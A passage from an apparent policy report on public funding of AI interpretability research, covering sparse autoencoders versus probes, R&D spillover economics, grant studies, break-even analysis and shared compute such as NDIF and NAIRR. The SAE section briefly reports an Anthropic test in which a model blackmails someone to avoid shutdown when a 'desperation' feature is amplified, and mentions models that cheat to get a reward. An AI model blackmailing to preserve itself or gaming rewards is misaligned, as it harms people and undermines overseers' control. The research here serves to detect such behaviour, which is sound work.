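AI may narrow the gap. Anthropic left parts of headvis unwritten and suggests that users have Claude Code, its coding tool, fill them in for their own model. Nanda found that a coding agent could reproduce the J-lens fairly well from the paper alone. If that becomes normal, the accompanying code will be worth less, though the published method will keep about the same value.

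People will still need correct results to check new code against. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an outsider's project, applies the J-lens to Ai2's open model at different stages of its training. Its creator made four wrong attempts that all gave plausible numbers, and found the errors only by comparing the results with a published lens. A maintained set of correct results may soon be more useful to researchers than another program.

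### How useful are SAEs?

A free tool has little public value if it doesn't work. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team published disappointing results from a practical test of using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' messages. The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results.

The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of messages not in its training data. A detector using only one SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features fit them and did well on similar messages, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

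These results are strong evidence against using SAEs to monitor for known problems, and OpenAI's monitoring system, which starts with probes, is consistent with them. But unlike an SAE, a probe needs examples of what it is meant to find. The test therefore shows little about how well SAEs help with problems nobody has thought of yet, the use that most interests people who worry about deception.

It is also hard to tell a good SAE from a bad one. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), common automatic scores can't distinguish SAEs for a trained model from SAEs for a model with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything a model learned. Funders should not judge SAEs by such scores alone.

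In May 2026, Anthropic reported that two features in one model both seemed to stand for the colour green, and described a partial way to tell such features apart. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, turning down one feature changed the answer to "red", while turning down the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about the computer codes for green, and it affected the answer only when the question was about those codes.

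The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar features, each with only one feature that would change the model's answer, and asked an AI model to rank the features in each group. On their scale, 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. When the ranking model saw only the text passages that activated each feature most, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also had information about the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to.

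Anthropic used the same method on features related to desperation, in a test where an AI assistant can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting out of desperation, and only that one led to blackmail when the researchers turned it up. So SAE-like features can help find a cause of dangerous behaviour, if researchers check them by experiment instead of trusting the labels.

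Cheaper tools, such as the J-lens, now compete with SAEs. Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also many more unimportant ones. In Anthropic's tests of an AI agent that audits other models, the J-lens did somewhat better than SAEs overall, but was much worse at noticing some problems, such as models that cheat to get a reward. Nanda considers both tools useful but flawed, and better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

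This affects what a government should buy. In early 2025, funding a large set of SAEs for every important open-weight model might have seemed sensible. But a J-lens costs tens of dollars even for a very large model, so a funder would now want to know what the SAEs can find that the J-lens can't. Google made Gemma Scope 2 after its own disappointing results, which shows that a generous release isn't necessarily the best use of the money.

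### Why companies give tools away

Companies often have commercial reasons to release tools. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected interpretability to help companies hire, and releasing tools adds to this benefit because researchers are more likely to notice a tool they can use. Releases also improve a company's reputation with programmers. One commenter on Anthropic's natural language autoencoders called them "huge news" and was glad to see the company "finally engage" with people who use open-weight models.

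Free tools can bring in customers as well. Gemma Scope makes Gemma more attractive to researchers, some of whom may later build products on Google's models. Anthropic advises users to finish headvis with Claude Code, a paid product. Outsiders also improve the tools they use, as the R-lens shows.

A developer can also lose little from a release. Anthropic's researchers had already built the J-lens display for their own use, and publishing it probably revealed little that would help a competitor sell a better model. This resembles the earlier case where company A loses nothing by publishing. A payment would do more to get companies to publish what the J-lens finds in their latest closed models.

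Companies release what suits them, so a long list of free tools is weak evidence that the market supplies the right ones. The list is still a reason for governments to be careful about paying for tools that a developer is likely to give away within the year. The case for public money is stronger for work that companies have already stepped back from, including repairs to existing tools, independent replications, and SAEs for models whose developers have no interest in building any.

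### What downloads cannot show

Reuse is hard to measure. SourcePulse's *jacobian-lens by anthropics* lists 811 stars for the J-lens code six days after its release. Stars are a kind of bookmark and a sign of interest, but some people who star a program never run it. Hugging Face does not track downloads of Neuronpedia's *jacobian-lens* files or of the R-lens files. A count of the original files would also miss versions made by outsiders, such as *jspace lenses*, a set for five open-weight models.

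Citations have the opposite problem, because they include papers that mention a tool without depending on it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for instance, describes Gemma Scope 2 in its background section. Even when a study relies on Gemma Scope 2 throughout, the release made a difference only if the researchers' alternative would have been worse, slower or more expensive. They might otherwise have used Llama Scope, trained a smaller SAE or studied an equally good question with a probe.

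A better test would count interpretability papers on Gemma 3 and on similar open-weight models without free SAEs, before and after Google's release in December 2025. If researchers published 50 more papers a year on Gemma 3 and 45 fewer on the other models, the release would have added only five papers a year and mostly changed which model researchers studied.

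## Studies of research funding in other fields

Nobody seems to have run a before-and-after comparison on interpretability funding. The best evidence on what research money achieves comes from studies of defence, medicine, energy and American companies in general. Economists look for cases where something close to chance decided how much money a project or company received, so that they can separate the effect of the money from the merits of the recipient.

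### Knowledge gained and business lost

A company's research can help others that use similar technology, because they can learn from it, but it can also take customers from those that sell similar products. If the harm to competitors were larger than the benefit from learning, companies might be doing too much research rather than too little, with each one spending heavily to take sales from the others.

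*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) could separate the two effects because companies that work on similar technologies often don't compete with each other. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data, covering 1,985 US companies instead of 705.

They measured how close two companies are in technology by comparing the kinds of patents they hold. Suppose company A has half its patents in chips and half in software, and company B has all its patents in chips. Multiplying their shares in each class and adding the results gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Dividing by a number that adjusts for how spread out each company's patents are (here 0.71) gives a score of about 0.71. Two companies with the same mix of patents score 1, and two with no class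 in common score 0. If B has built up $100 million of research, it adds $71 million to the pool of outside knowledge that A can draw on. The same calculation using sales in each industry instead of patents gives a second pool, the research of A's rivals.

Lucking and colleagues found that a company's market value relative to its assets was about 3 per cent higher when its technological neighbours did 10 per cent more research, and a little under 1 per cent lower when its rivals did 10 per cent more.

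A boom could explain part of the first result, since it would raise both research and share prices across a technology. To deal with this, the researchers used changes in state and federal tax credits, which make research cheaper for reasons that have little to do with how promising the technology is. The estimated benefit from neighbours fell by two-thirds, to about 1 per cent, and the loss to rivals stayed the same. Frontier developers are both neighbours and rivals, so on these figures the gain and the loss from a competitor's research would almost cancel out. This helps to explain why a developer might neither fear its rivals' interpretability research nor want to pay for it.

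The main result rests on productivity instead of market value, and there the estimate did not shrink when they used the tax credits. They calculated the yearly return on extra research as follows:

return to society = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 per cent

return to the company = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6 per cent

The median company's yearly output is 2.345 times its stock of research. A company's output rises by 0.015 per cent when its own research grows by 1 per cent, and by 0.231 per cent when its neighbours' research does. The effect on rivals' market value is 0.086, and the calculation treats half of that as lost output and half as lower prices.

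An extra $100 of research adds about $58 a year to the output of the whole economy, of which the company that paid for it can expect about $14. About $10 of that $14 is business taken from rivals, so the $14 overstates the company's own contribution. In the 2013 study, the two returns were 55.0 and 20.7 per cent. The ratio of the economy's return to the company's has therefore risen from under three to over four, mostly because the newer estimate of the company's return is lower.

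The calculation assumes that all companies have the same sales, amount of research and ties to one another. Other methods give different answers. The US government spends nearly $150 billion a year on research and development, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) describes estimates of the return on that spending as wildly different. The conclusion that society gains more than the company does is safer than the specific ratio of four to one.

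The ratio for interpretability could be higher or lower. The sample consists of listed companies with patents, up to 2015, while interpretability researchers mostly produce papers, code and files. The method would undervalue research whose main benefit is safety, because a prevented accident does not show up in any company's output. It would also miss the harm if the research sped up AI that society was not ready for. A developer that keeps a finding secret creates a much smaller spillover than the average patent-holder, since a patent has to describe the invention.

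Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller companies produce lower social returns, because they tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn. This would count against subsidies only for interpretability start-ups that work in such niches. A start-up that develops tools for language models does not, because companies across the AI industry can use what it learns.

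None of this shows what a subsidy would do, since a company may go ahead without one even when its research mostly benefits others. To find out, economists need to compare what happens with and without public money.

### Does public money add research?

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studies government funding of company research in many rich countries. Governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The paper therefore uses changes in defence research, which depend more on wars and military priorities than on an industry's commercial prospects. When public funding rose by 10 per cent, companies increased their own research spending by about 4.3 per cent, so public money increased private spending rather than replacing it. The companies also employed more research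 staff, so the extra spending did not go only to higher pay.

One explanation is that a government contract pays for laboratories and training that a company can then use for its own projects. This could happen in interpretability if a developer built tools for a defence programme such as AI Forge and kept using them afterwards. But most proposals for interpretability funding involve grants to universities, and these grants would not pay for anything at a developer.

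The percentages don't transfer well to interpretability either. Suppose governments spent $20 million a year on it and developers spent $200 million. A 10 per cent rise in public money would be $2 million, and a 4.3 per cent rise in private money would be $8.6 million. Developers seem unlikely to respond to $2 million of grants by spending over four times as much themselves. Such a response would be even less plausible if the public share were smaller.

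Medical research grants are closer to the usual proposals for funding interpretability, because the money goes mainly to universities. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*. Panels of scientists score the applications, and the NIH uses the scores to rank applications within each panel. Separate institutes, most of them responsible for particular diseases or organs, then fund applications in order of rank until their money runs out. One application can therefore be funded while an equally good one is not, because the second faced stronger competition on its panel or went to an institute with less money. Azoulay and colleagues used these chance differences to compare research areas that received more money with similar areas that received less.

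An extra $10 million of research funding led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so counting only patents for the intended disease would have missed them. The R-lens has a similar history, as it grew out of work on image recognition.

ARI, an American advocacy group, cites the NIH as a precedent for federal spending on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems are safe and reliable), arguing that the NIH increased patenting without crowding out private investment. The precedent supports the idea that companies build on university research, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a patent shows that a company expects to make money from an idea. Drug companies have a strong reason to turn public research into products. An AI developer has less reason to adopt a university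 method for finding faults in its own model, unless customers or the law require it.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small businesses. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded them from the top down until the money ran out. Companies just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, so later differences between them were probably due to the grants. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 to 19 per cent. It also increased patents and revenue, and the effect was greatest for companies that were short of money. Second-stage grants of about $1 million had much less effect.

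Howell concluded that the first grants worked because they let companies build and test a prototype, which fitted the evidence better than the idea that an award impressed investors. This suggests that a small public grant is most useful to a new group with an untested idea. Timaeus, which started with $143,000 from Manifund's donors, looks like an example, although its founders might have found the money elsewhere. Goodfire is well past that stage, so a government grant to it is more likely to pay for something it would have done anyway.

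### When the money goes into pay

Most research money goes on salaries, and training more researchers takes years. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) compared US government research spending with the earnings of scientists and engineers from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. Pay rose significantly when spending rose, especially in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Private employers had to match the higher pay, so they could afford fewer researchers and did somewhat less research of their own.

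Moretti and colleagues' results on employment are more encouraging, but the two studies do not necessarily conflict. Pay should rise most when funding grows faster than the supply of trained people, and less when employers have time to recruit.

Suppose a government gives universities $10 million for one year of interpretability research. An experienced researcher costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, so the universities hope to hire 20. But there are few such researchers and developers want them too, so the universities have to spend $1 million on each. The grant then funds only ten researchers, and half of it goes to higher pay.

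If six of those ten leave other interpretability teams that can't replace them, the field has gained only four.

| What happens | Researchers hired | Researchers added to the field | Cost for each one added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay stays the same and all the hires are new to the field | 20 | 20 | $0.5 million |
| Pay doubles and all the hires are new to the field | 10 | 10 | $1 million |
| Pay doubles and six hires leave other interpretability teams | 10 | 4 | $2.5 million |

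The second row is already worse than Goolsbee's range, because if an estimate is 50 per cent too high, the true effect is two-thirds of the estimate, not half.

Whether such a grant is still worthwhile depends on whether the government counts the higher pay as a benefit. Suppose that 20 researchers would have produced $18 million of public benefit and ten produce $9 million. Taxpayers have spent $10 million to get $9 million of benefit. But $5 million of that spending was a transfer to researchers and used up no resources. If their gain counts too, society gave up $5 million worth of other work and got $9 million in return. Most finance ministries would be uneasy about justifying a programme by counting pay rises for people who are already well paid.

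Higher salaries would probably absorb a larger share of new funding in interpretability than in most fields. The field is so small that a few large grants could raise pay throughout it, even if the 2025 count of 122 interpretability staff was only half the true number. Developers and well-funded start-ups would also compete for the same people. University pay scales might keep a grant from raising salaries, but the university might then be unable to hire experienced researchers.

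Newcomers are easier to find, partly through programmes such as MATS. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, the same $10 million would pay for 100 years of students' work, provided there were enough good applicants and supervisors. Supervisors are likely to run short first, because they are the same experienced researchers whom developers want to hire. Spending on computing avoids most of the problem, since interpretability researchers use far too few chips to affect the price of chips. Coding agents may also help, because the more of the work they do, the less a grant depends on hiring scarce people.

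### Moving researchers to a different topic

A government may care less about adding researchers than about changing what they study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also used NIH data, and measured how far scientists would change their research topics for a given amount of money. Besides general grants, the NIH invites applications on topics it chooses, and Myers compared these topics with scientists' earlier work.

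Even a small change of topic took a substantial amount of money. A scientist who switches topics has to learn a new literature, perhaps buy new equipment, and compete with people who already know the subject. But the scientists who applied for these targeted grants were more productive than usual, and Myers thought this might more than make up for the extra cost.

In interpretability, the obvious change would be from inventing methods to checking them, in line with the expert survey. Such a move should be easier than in medicine, where a new topic can mean new animals, patients or laboratory equipment. Someone who trains sparse autoencoders already has the skills and software to test them. Google DeepMind's team shows that experienced people can change direction quickly, although it chose to do so and didn't need to win a grant first.

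The risk to a researcher's career may be greater. If reviewers dismiss practical tests as mere engineering, a young academic who spends two years checking other people's methods may have trouble getting a job, and the grant would have to make up for that. Longer contracts or permanent posts for this work might be more effective than larger two-year grants. A targeted programme could also attract people who describe their existing plans in new words. The funder would need to compare what grant recipients publish with their earlier work, as Myers did with applications.

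### A few large companies and short-lived results

The company studies average over hundreds or thousands of companies, so their results are a poor guide to frontier AI, where a handful of developers decide most of what happens. If Anthropic alone changed its mind about interpretability, the effect could be larger than that of any current grant programme.

Some kinds of public funding are also less useful because there are so few companies. Howell found the largest effects where companies were short of cash, and frontier developers are not. They also have more reason than small companies to do the research without help. A university grant, on the other hand, is too small to let a developer cut its own budget. The greater risk is that developers hire the people the grant has trained, who would still do interpretability research but might not publish it.

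Results in interpretability also go out of date quickly, which lowers the return on some of them. *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D* (Gerard, 2026), an introduction to a lecture by the economist, reports that technology development brings returns almost at once, but basic research takes about 20 years to have its greatest effect. Few sets of sparse autoencoders will still be in use after three years.

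The return on research can depend heavily on how quickly its value falls. Suppose $100 of research produces $58 of benefit in its first year, as Lucking and colleagues estimate. If its value then falls by 15 per cent a year, it produces 58 ÷ 0.15, or about $387, over its lifetime. If its value falls by half each year, it produces 58 ÷ 0.5, or $116, which barely covers the cost even before discounting later benefits. An SAE for one version of Gemma is like the second case. A general method may be like the first or better, since researchers were still improving on relevance propagation more than ten years after its invention.

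Short-lived results also strengthen the case for fast grants, but politicians may favour quick results simply to get credit for them. As Gerard points out, politicians are unlikely to get credit for basic research within a reasonable time, so they may prefer to fund development work. In interpretability, developers already have most reason to fund that work themselves.

### How much would the research have to achieve?

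Nobody can say with confidence how much interpretability research reduces the risk from AI. A government can instead use break-even analysis to calculate how large the reduction would have to be for the benefits of the research to equal its cost. Judging whether a reduction of that size is plausible is easier than predicting the exact result.

RAND, the research organisation where Hitch worked, has applied this reasoning to AI. In October 2025 it published a report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. A 2026 study applied break-even analysis to research. According to a Dutch-language discussion page, Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the study examined whether a major national investment in AI trustworthiness could be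 justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

A simple version of the method needs only the yearly cost of the research, the damage an accident would do, and the yearly chance of that accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that a research programme costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent an AI accident that would do $500 billion of damage. Multiplying the damage by the yearly chance of the accident gives the expected yearly loss. Dividing the programme's yearly cost by that loss gives the share of the risk that the research must remove to break even. The result depends most on the chance of the accident.

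| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected yearly loss | Share of the risk a $1 billion programme must remove | Share a $100 million programme must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1 billion | 100% | 10% |
| 2% | $10 billion | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | $50 billion | 2% | 0.2% |

Someone who puts the chance at 0.2 per cent should reject the larger programme, because it would have to remove the whole risk to break even, but at 10 per cent they should accept it even if the research reduces the risk very little. People may therefore disagree about public funding because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

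In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones makes a similar calculation for a much worse outcome. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, it could justify spending 5 per cent of output a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent a year is worthwhile, even with no weight given to the lives of future generations.

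One per cent of US output is roughly $300 billion a year, or 2,000 times the highest of Longterm Wiki's estimates for interpretability worldwide. But Jones's figure covers everything that might reduce the risk from AI, including measures other than research, so it doesn't show how much should go to interpretability.

Break-even analysis can also make cheap research look better than it is. In the middle row of the table, a $100 million programme has to remove only 1 per cent of the risk to break even, but that risk must be one that would have remained without the programme, and someone has to use the results. They might not, just as the monitoring system was not running during OpenAI's July 2026 breach. If developers used a new monitoring tool only half the time, it would have to be twice as effective to break even. The case for funding it would then depend as much on whether developers adopted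 it as on the research itself.

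## Public compute and access to model internals

A government can avoid most of the pay problem by buying computing time instead of researchers' time. The US government has tried this with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free online service that lets researchers examine large open-weight models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for it to Northeastern University, where David Bau directs the project. According to HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, the project runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and the NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025.

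NDIF's founders surveyed 184 papers and found that most interpretability researchers were working on models far weaker than the best available. They meant NDIF to address this problem, so it is a useful test of public computing. If the service works as intended, researchers should now be studying larger models.

### How a shared server runs an experiment

Researchers write their experiments in NNsight, a free software library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NNsight and NDIF, give an example that uses Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher gives the model the words "The truth is the", sets three activations in one of its middle layers to 10, and asks for the next word. The change reverses the meaning of the output, so that the model produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment then goes through these steps:

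1. NNsight records the researcher's instructions as an intervention graph, which lists each operation and the values it needs. Some entries read a value from the model's calculation, and others write a changed value back into it.
2. The researcher's laptop sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
3. NDIF's server, which already has the model in memory, runs the model and carries out the extra operations when it reaches the right layers.
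4. The server sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

The graph cannot contain loops. For example, a change to layer 16 cannot depend on something the model computes in layer 20 of the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 16.

The edits last for one run and do not alter the stored model, so several people can use the same copy without affecting each other's results. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also lets staff inspect models remotely. But Garçon lets users run any code they like, which makes sharing a copy unsafe, so each user needs a separate one.

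### What sharing saves

Loading a model often takes much longer than experimenting on it. On a server with four high-end chips, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed about 6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to run a standard experiment on 32 short texts. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. If that continued to 405 billion weights, loading would take about five minutes. NDIF avoids this wait when the model is already in memory, but adds a roughly constant delay for sending the experiment and its results. In the team's tests, NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

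The larger saving is in hardware. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. A research group using 80-gigabyte chips would need 11 just to hold the weights, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. NDIF has one server with eight newer 141-gigabyte chips, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes.

Whether sharing also saves money depends on how many people use the service. At $4 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server costs $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year if it runs continuously. Suppose each research group works with the model for 1,000 hours a year, but the model is calculating for only a tenth of that time and sits idle for the rest while people read results and write code.

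| Groups | Cost if each rents a server | Hours of calculation | Cost of one shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $160,000 | 500 | $280,000 |
| 10 | $320,000 | 1,000 | $280,000 |
| 50 | $1.6 million | 5,000 | $280,000 |

With five groups, giving each one money to rent its own server would be cheaper. With 50, sharing would cost less than a fifth as much, although users would sometimes have to wait. These figures exclude staff, who may matter more. Each group with its own server needs someone who can split a huge model across several chips and keep it running, while NDIF has to solve that problem only once.

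### Models, users and papers

In mid-2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion weights) and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion. It labelled the two smaller models "hot" and the two larger ones "warm", which probably means users have to wait for the larger ones to load. The eight-chip server is too small to hold both larger models at once. The models that universities find hardest to run themselves may therefore be the slowest to start on the service.

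People at American institutions can use NDIF's computers, as can foreign researchers with an American collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware, and those who do benefit from the public grant without using public computers. NDIF's home page counts more than 110 papers that used either NDIF or NNsight, so the figure doesn't show how many used the public computers. Another NDIF page listed 32 papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF" in April 2026.

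If NDIF had spent half of the $9 million by then, it had spent roughly $140,000 for each of the 32 papers. If only eight of them depended on the service, the figure would be about $560,000. These estimates overstate the cost in that the grant also pays for software and for a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges, but they leave out the cost of a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that NDIF uses and the NSF also supports.

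*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week trial of a European copy of the service at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, run as part of a master's programme. The team had eight graphics chips and needed five of them for a model with 70 billion weights. Twenty-nine researchers applied and the team accepted 16, from seven countries. Requests rose from a handful a day to more than 700 on one day in the last week. Users rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, but complained of interruptions and slow downloads.

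The free service drew 29 applicants, a modest number given that it was open to much of Europe, though the team advertised it only by email and on Discord, an online chat service. The accepted applicants had said they needed a lot of computing, but the trial also included experiments on GPT-2 small, which runs on a laptop. Some researchers use small models because they are easier to understand, which remains true even when access to large models is free.

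*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey published in August, reports that detailed interpretability research still concentrates on small and mid-sized models. According to the survey, models with 70 billion weights or more are difficult to study because they have more parts that can interact, may pack more concepts into the same activations, and may spread the cause of any one word across more of the network. More chips help researchers run experiments on these models, but do not make the results easier to understand. It would take a new survey like the one of 184 papers to tell whether NDIF has narrowed the gap in model size across the field.

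### What would researchers have done anyway?

The service's effect is clearer in individual papers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how models keep track of what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, two people each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them thinks a container holds. The paper proposed that the model labels each person, container and drink as first or second, finds the label of the right drink, and uses that label to look back for the word.

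To test this, the researchers copied activations from the model's run on a second story into its run on the original. When they copied the label, the answer changed to the drink in that position in the original story. When they copied activations from later layers, the answer changed to the drink from the second story. Both results fitted their explanation.

The researchers ran models with 14 and 70 billion weights on two chips of their own, and used NDIF only for Llama 3.1 405B. Their main results come from the 70-billion model, and results for the largest model are in an appendix. They would probably have made the discovery without NDIF, but the service let them examine it in a model almost six times as large. Bau is one of the researchers, so this example comes from the group best placed to use the service.

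Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used NDIF for most of the main experiments in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which showed that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B's layers mostly refines the prediction of the next word and contributes little to later words. The service was more of a convenience for them. Prakash and colleagues ran a model of this size on two chips, and Christopher Potts, one of the Stanford researchers, had just received his philanthropic grant, so his group could probably have rented the hardware.

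The strongest case for NDIF may be a project that needed a very large model only briefly. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) presents an alternative to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that needs less compute. The researchers collected a million sets of activations with Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tools, then used a consumer graphics card to find features in Llama models with 70 and 405 billion weights. At the time, the largest model with openly released SAEs had 27 billion weights. They found features that were easy to interpret, such as one for the word "How", but they picked their examples by hand. They could not run the usual quality tests because collecting enough activations would have cost too much.

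Remote access generally makes it hard to move large numbers of activations. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 activations for each word at a given layer, or about 33 kilobytes. The activations for a million words come to 33 gigabytes, which a researcher can download overnight. But large SAEs often train on activations for billions of words, and each billion takes up 33 terabytes. A researcher could train the SAE on the server instead, but this would occupy the server for a long time. NDIF is therefore better suited to testing an idea on a large model than to producing a collection of SAEs like Gemma Scope.

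Renting computing power has also become a more realistic alternative. Neel Nanda's group used about $32 worth of computing to fit the J-lens to a model almost as large as Llama 3.1 405B, so a skilled group can now do a single experiment of this kind without public help. NDIF is more likely to help students, researchers at smaller universities, and people who need to use a large model repeatedly.

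The NNsight software might have existed without the government too, since philanthropic funders could plausibly have paid for it. Open Philanthropy (2024), now called Coefficient Giving, gave Northeastern $1.1 million over two years for Bau's interpretability research, which it had supported since 2022. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank both Open Philanthropy and the NSF. However, philanthropic funders had not offered to run a free national service for four years.

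To measure its effect, a future service with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and later compare the models that the winners and losers studied. The German trial chose applicants for their expertise and need, so comparing them with the 13 it turned down would be misleading.

### Does general computing reach the field?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers computing, data and software for any AI subject, whereas NDIF is built for interpretability. NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by its second anniversary, with help from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors.

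The pilot had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026, when the NSF announced a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will run the website where researchers apply, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train users. This should make existing resources easier to use, but the centre will still depend on other organisations for chips.

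Interpretability seems to be a small part of NAIRR. One of the five projects in the anniversary article, NDIF, is about interpretability. The others concern farm pests, cancer treatment, the security of AI coding assistants, and a simulated world in which AI systems untie knots. None of the seven projects featured in NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* is about interpretability; they include work on the water cycle, farm robots and space weather. The cancer project seems to be on both lists, which makes the total one in 11, or 9 per cent. With so few projects, the true share could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and NAIRR chose these projects for publicity, so they may not be representative.

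The first 35 projects are not much more informative. The San Diego centre (SDSC, 2024) lists their subjects as including the safety and security of language models, privacy, and uses of AI in particular sciences. *Mark Crovella Awarded Project from First-of-its-kind NSF Backed Program* (Thurston) describes one project that examines whether models are biased against certain groups. That would count as interpretability if it explained where the bias comes from, but not if it only measured the models' answers.

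Conference paper counts give another estimate of how many NAIRR projects study interpretability. Safety made up 6.1 per cent of papers in 2025, and about a third of those were on interpretability, or about 2 per cent of all papers. If NAIRR's 800 projects had the same mix, about 16 would study interpretability. The real number could be lower, because many NAIRR projects apply AI to other sciences. A range of 1 to 5 per cent, or 8 to 40 projects, seems reasonable but is still a guess.

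A small share of NAIRR could be enough for interpretability. Researchers requested nearly 100 million chip-hours in the program's first year, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, one of NAIRR's nonprofit contributors. One per cent of that would run NDIF's eight-chip server for 14 years. NAIRR's support for NDIF helps many interpretability groups through a single project, so a count of projects understates NAIRR's effect.

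How researchers can use the computing may matter more than how much they get. University supercomputers usually give each user a set of machines for a fixed time, but interpretability researchers often want to run an experiment for a few seconds, look at the result and try another. When Heithoff and colleagues installed their service on a second university's cluster, time limits prevented them from keeping a model running continuously, and they had to rebuild much of the software to meet security rules. A grant of chip-hours would leave each research group to solve the same problems. Government Technology reports that researchers don't always understand which NAIRR resources suit their work, and the new centre's support staff could help them choose. Governments can also include computing in research grants, as AI Forge does for its teams.

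Some company contributions are of limited use for interpretability research. NAIRR Pilot slides name NVIDIA, OpenAI and Palantir among the contributors, and Anthropic offers its models to research teams that need them. NVIDIA's chips are useful for any experiment, but free use of Claude or ChatGPT normally lets a researcher see only the model's answers, not its activations.

### A standard for looking inside closed models

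Public compute lets researchers study the internals of only those models whose developers publish the weights. NDIF could not host Claude or Gemini, however many chips it had. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators of AI models also see only the models' outputs.

In their submission to the US government, Bau and colleagues proposed a technical standard to change this. Outsiders would send experiments to the developer, much as they send intervention graphs to NDIF. The developer would run them on its own secure computers and return the results, keeping its weights and training methods secret. It could also monitor what people did and limit how much data they downloaded. Bau and colleagues compared this to the web, where a site keeps its server's code secret but anyone can study the pages it sends out. They asked for a working group at NIST, the US standards agency,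 to develop the details.

They also pointed out that research on reasoning models had concentrated on China's DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to its own models' internals. Outsiders now have a little more access. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, among those NDIF offers, but this model is much smaller than the ones OpenAI sells.

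The proposal would provide a level of access between two existing ones, a chatbot's interface and a full download of the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends similar intermediate access for powerful models that would be risky to release openly, through either downloads for approved researchers or controlled environments that keep the weights inaccessible.

| Type of access | Can outsiders see and change activations? | Who holds the weights? | Main drawback |
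|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | No | Developer | Rules out most interpretability research |
| Proposed standard | Yes, on the developer's system | Developer | Results could reveal secrets |
| Work on the developer's premises | Yes, if the developer agrees | Developer | Few people can take part |
| Download for approved researchers | Yes | Developer and researchers | One leak is permanent |
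| Open weights | Yes | Anyone | The developer cannot withdraw the model |

### Could outsiders steal the model?

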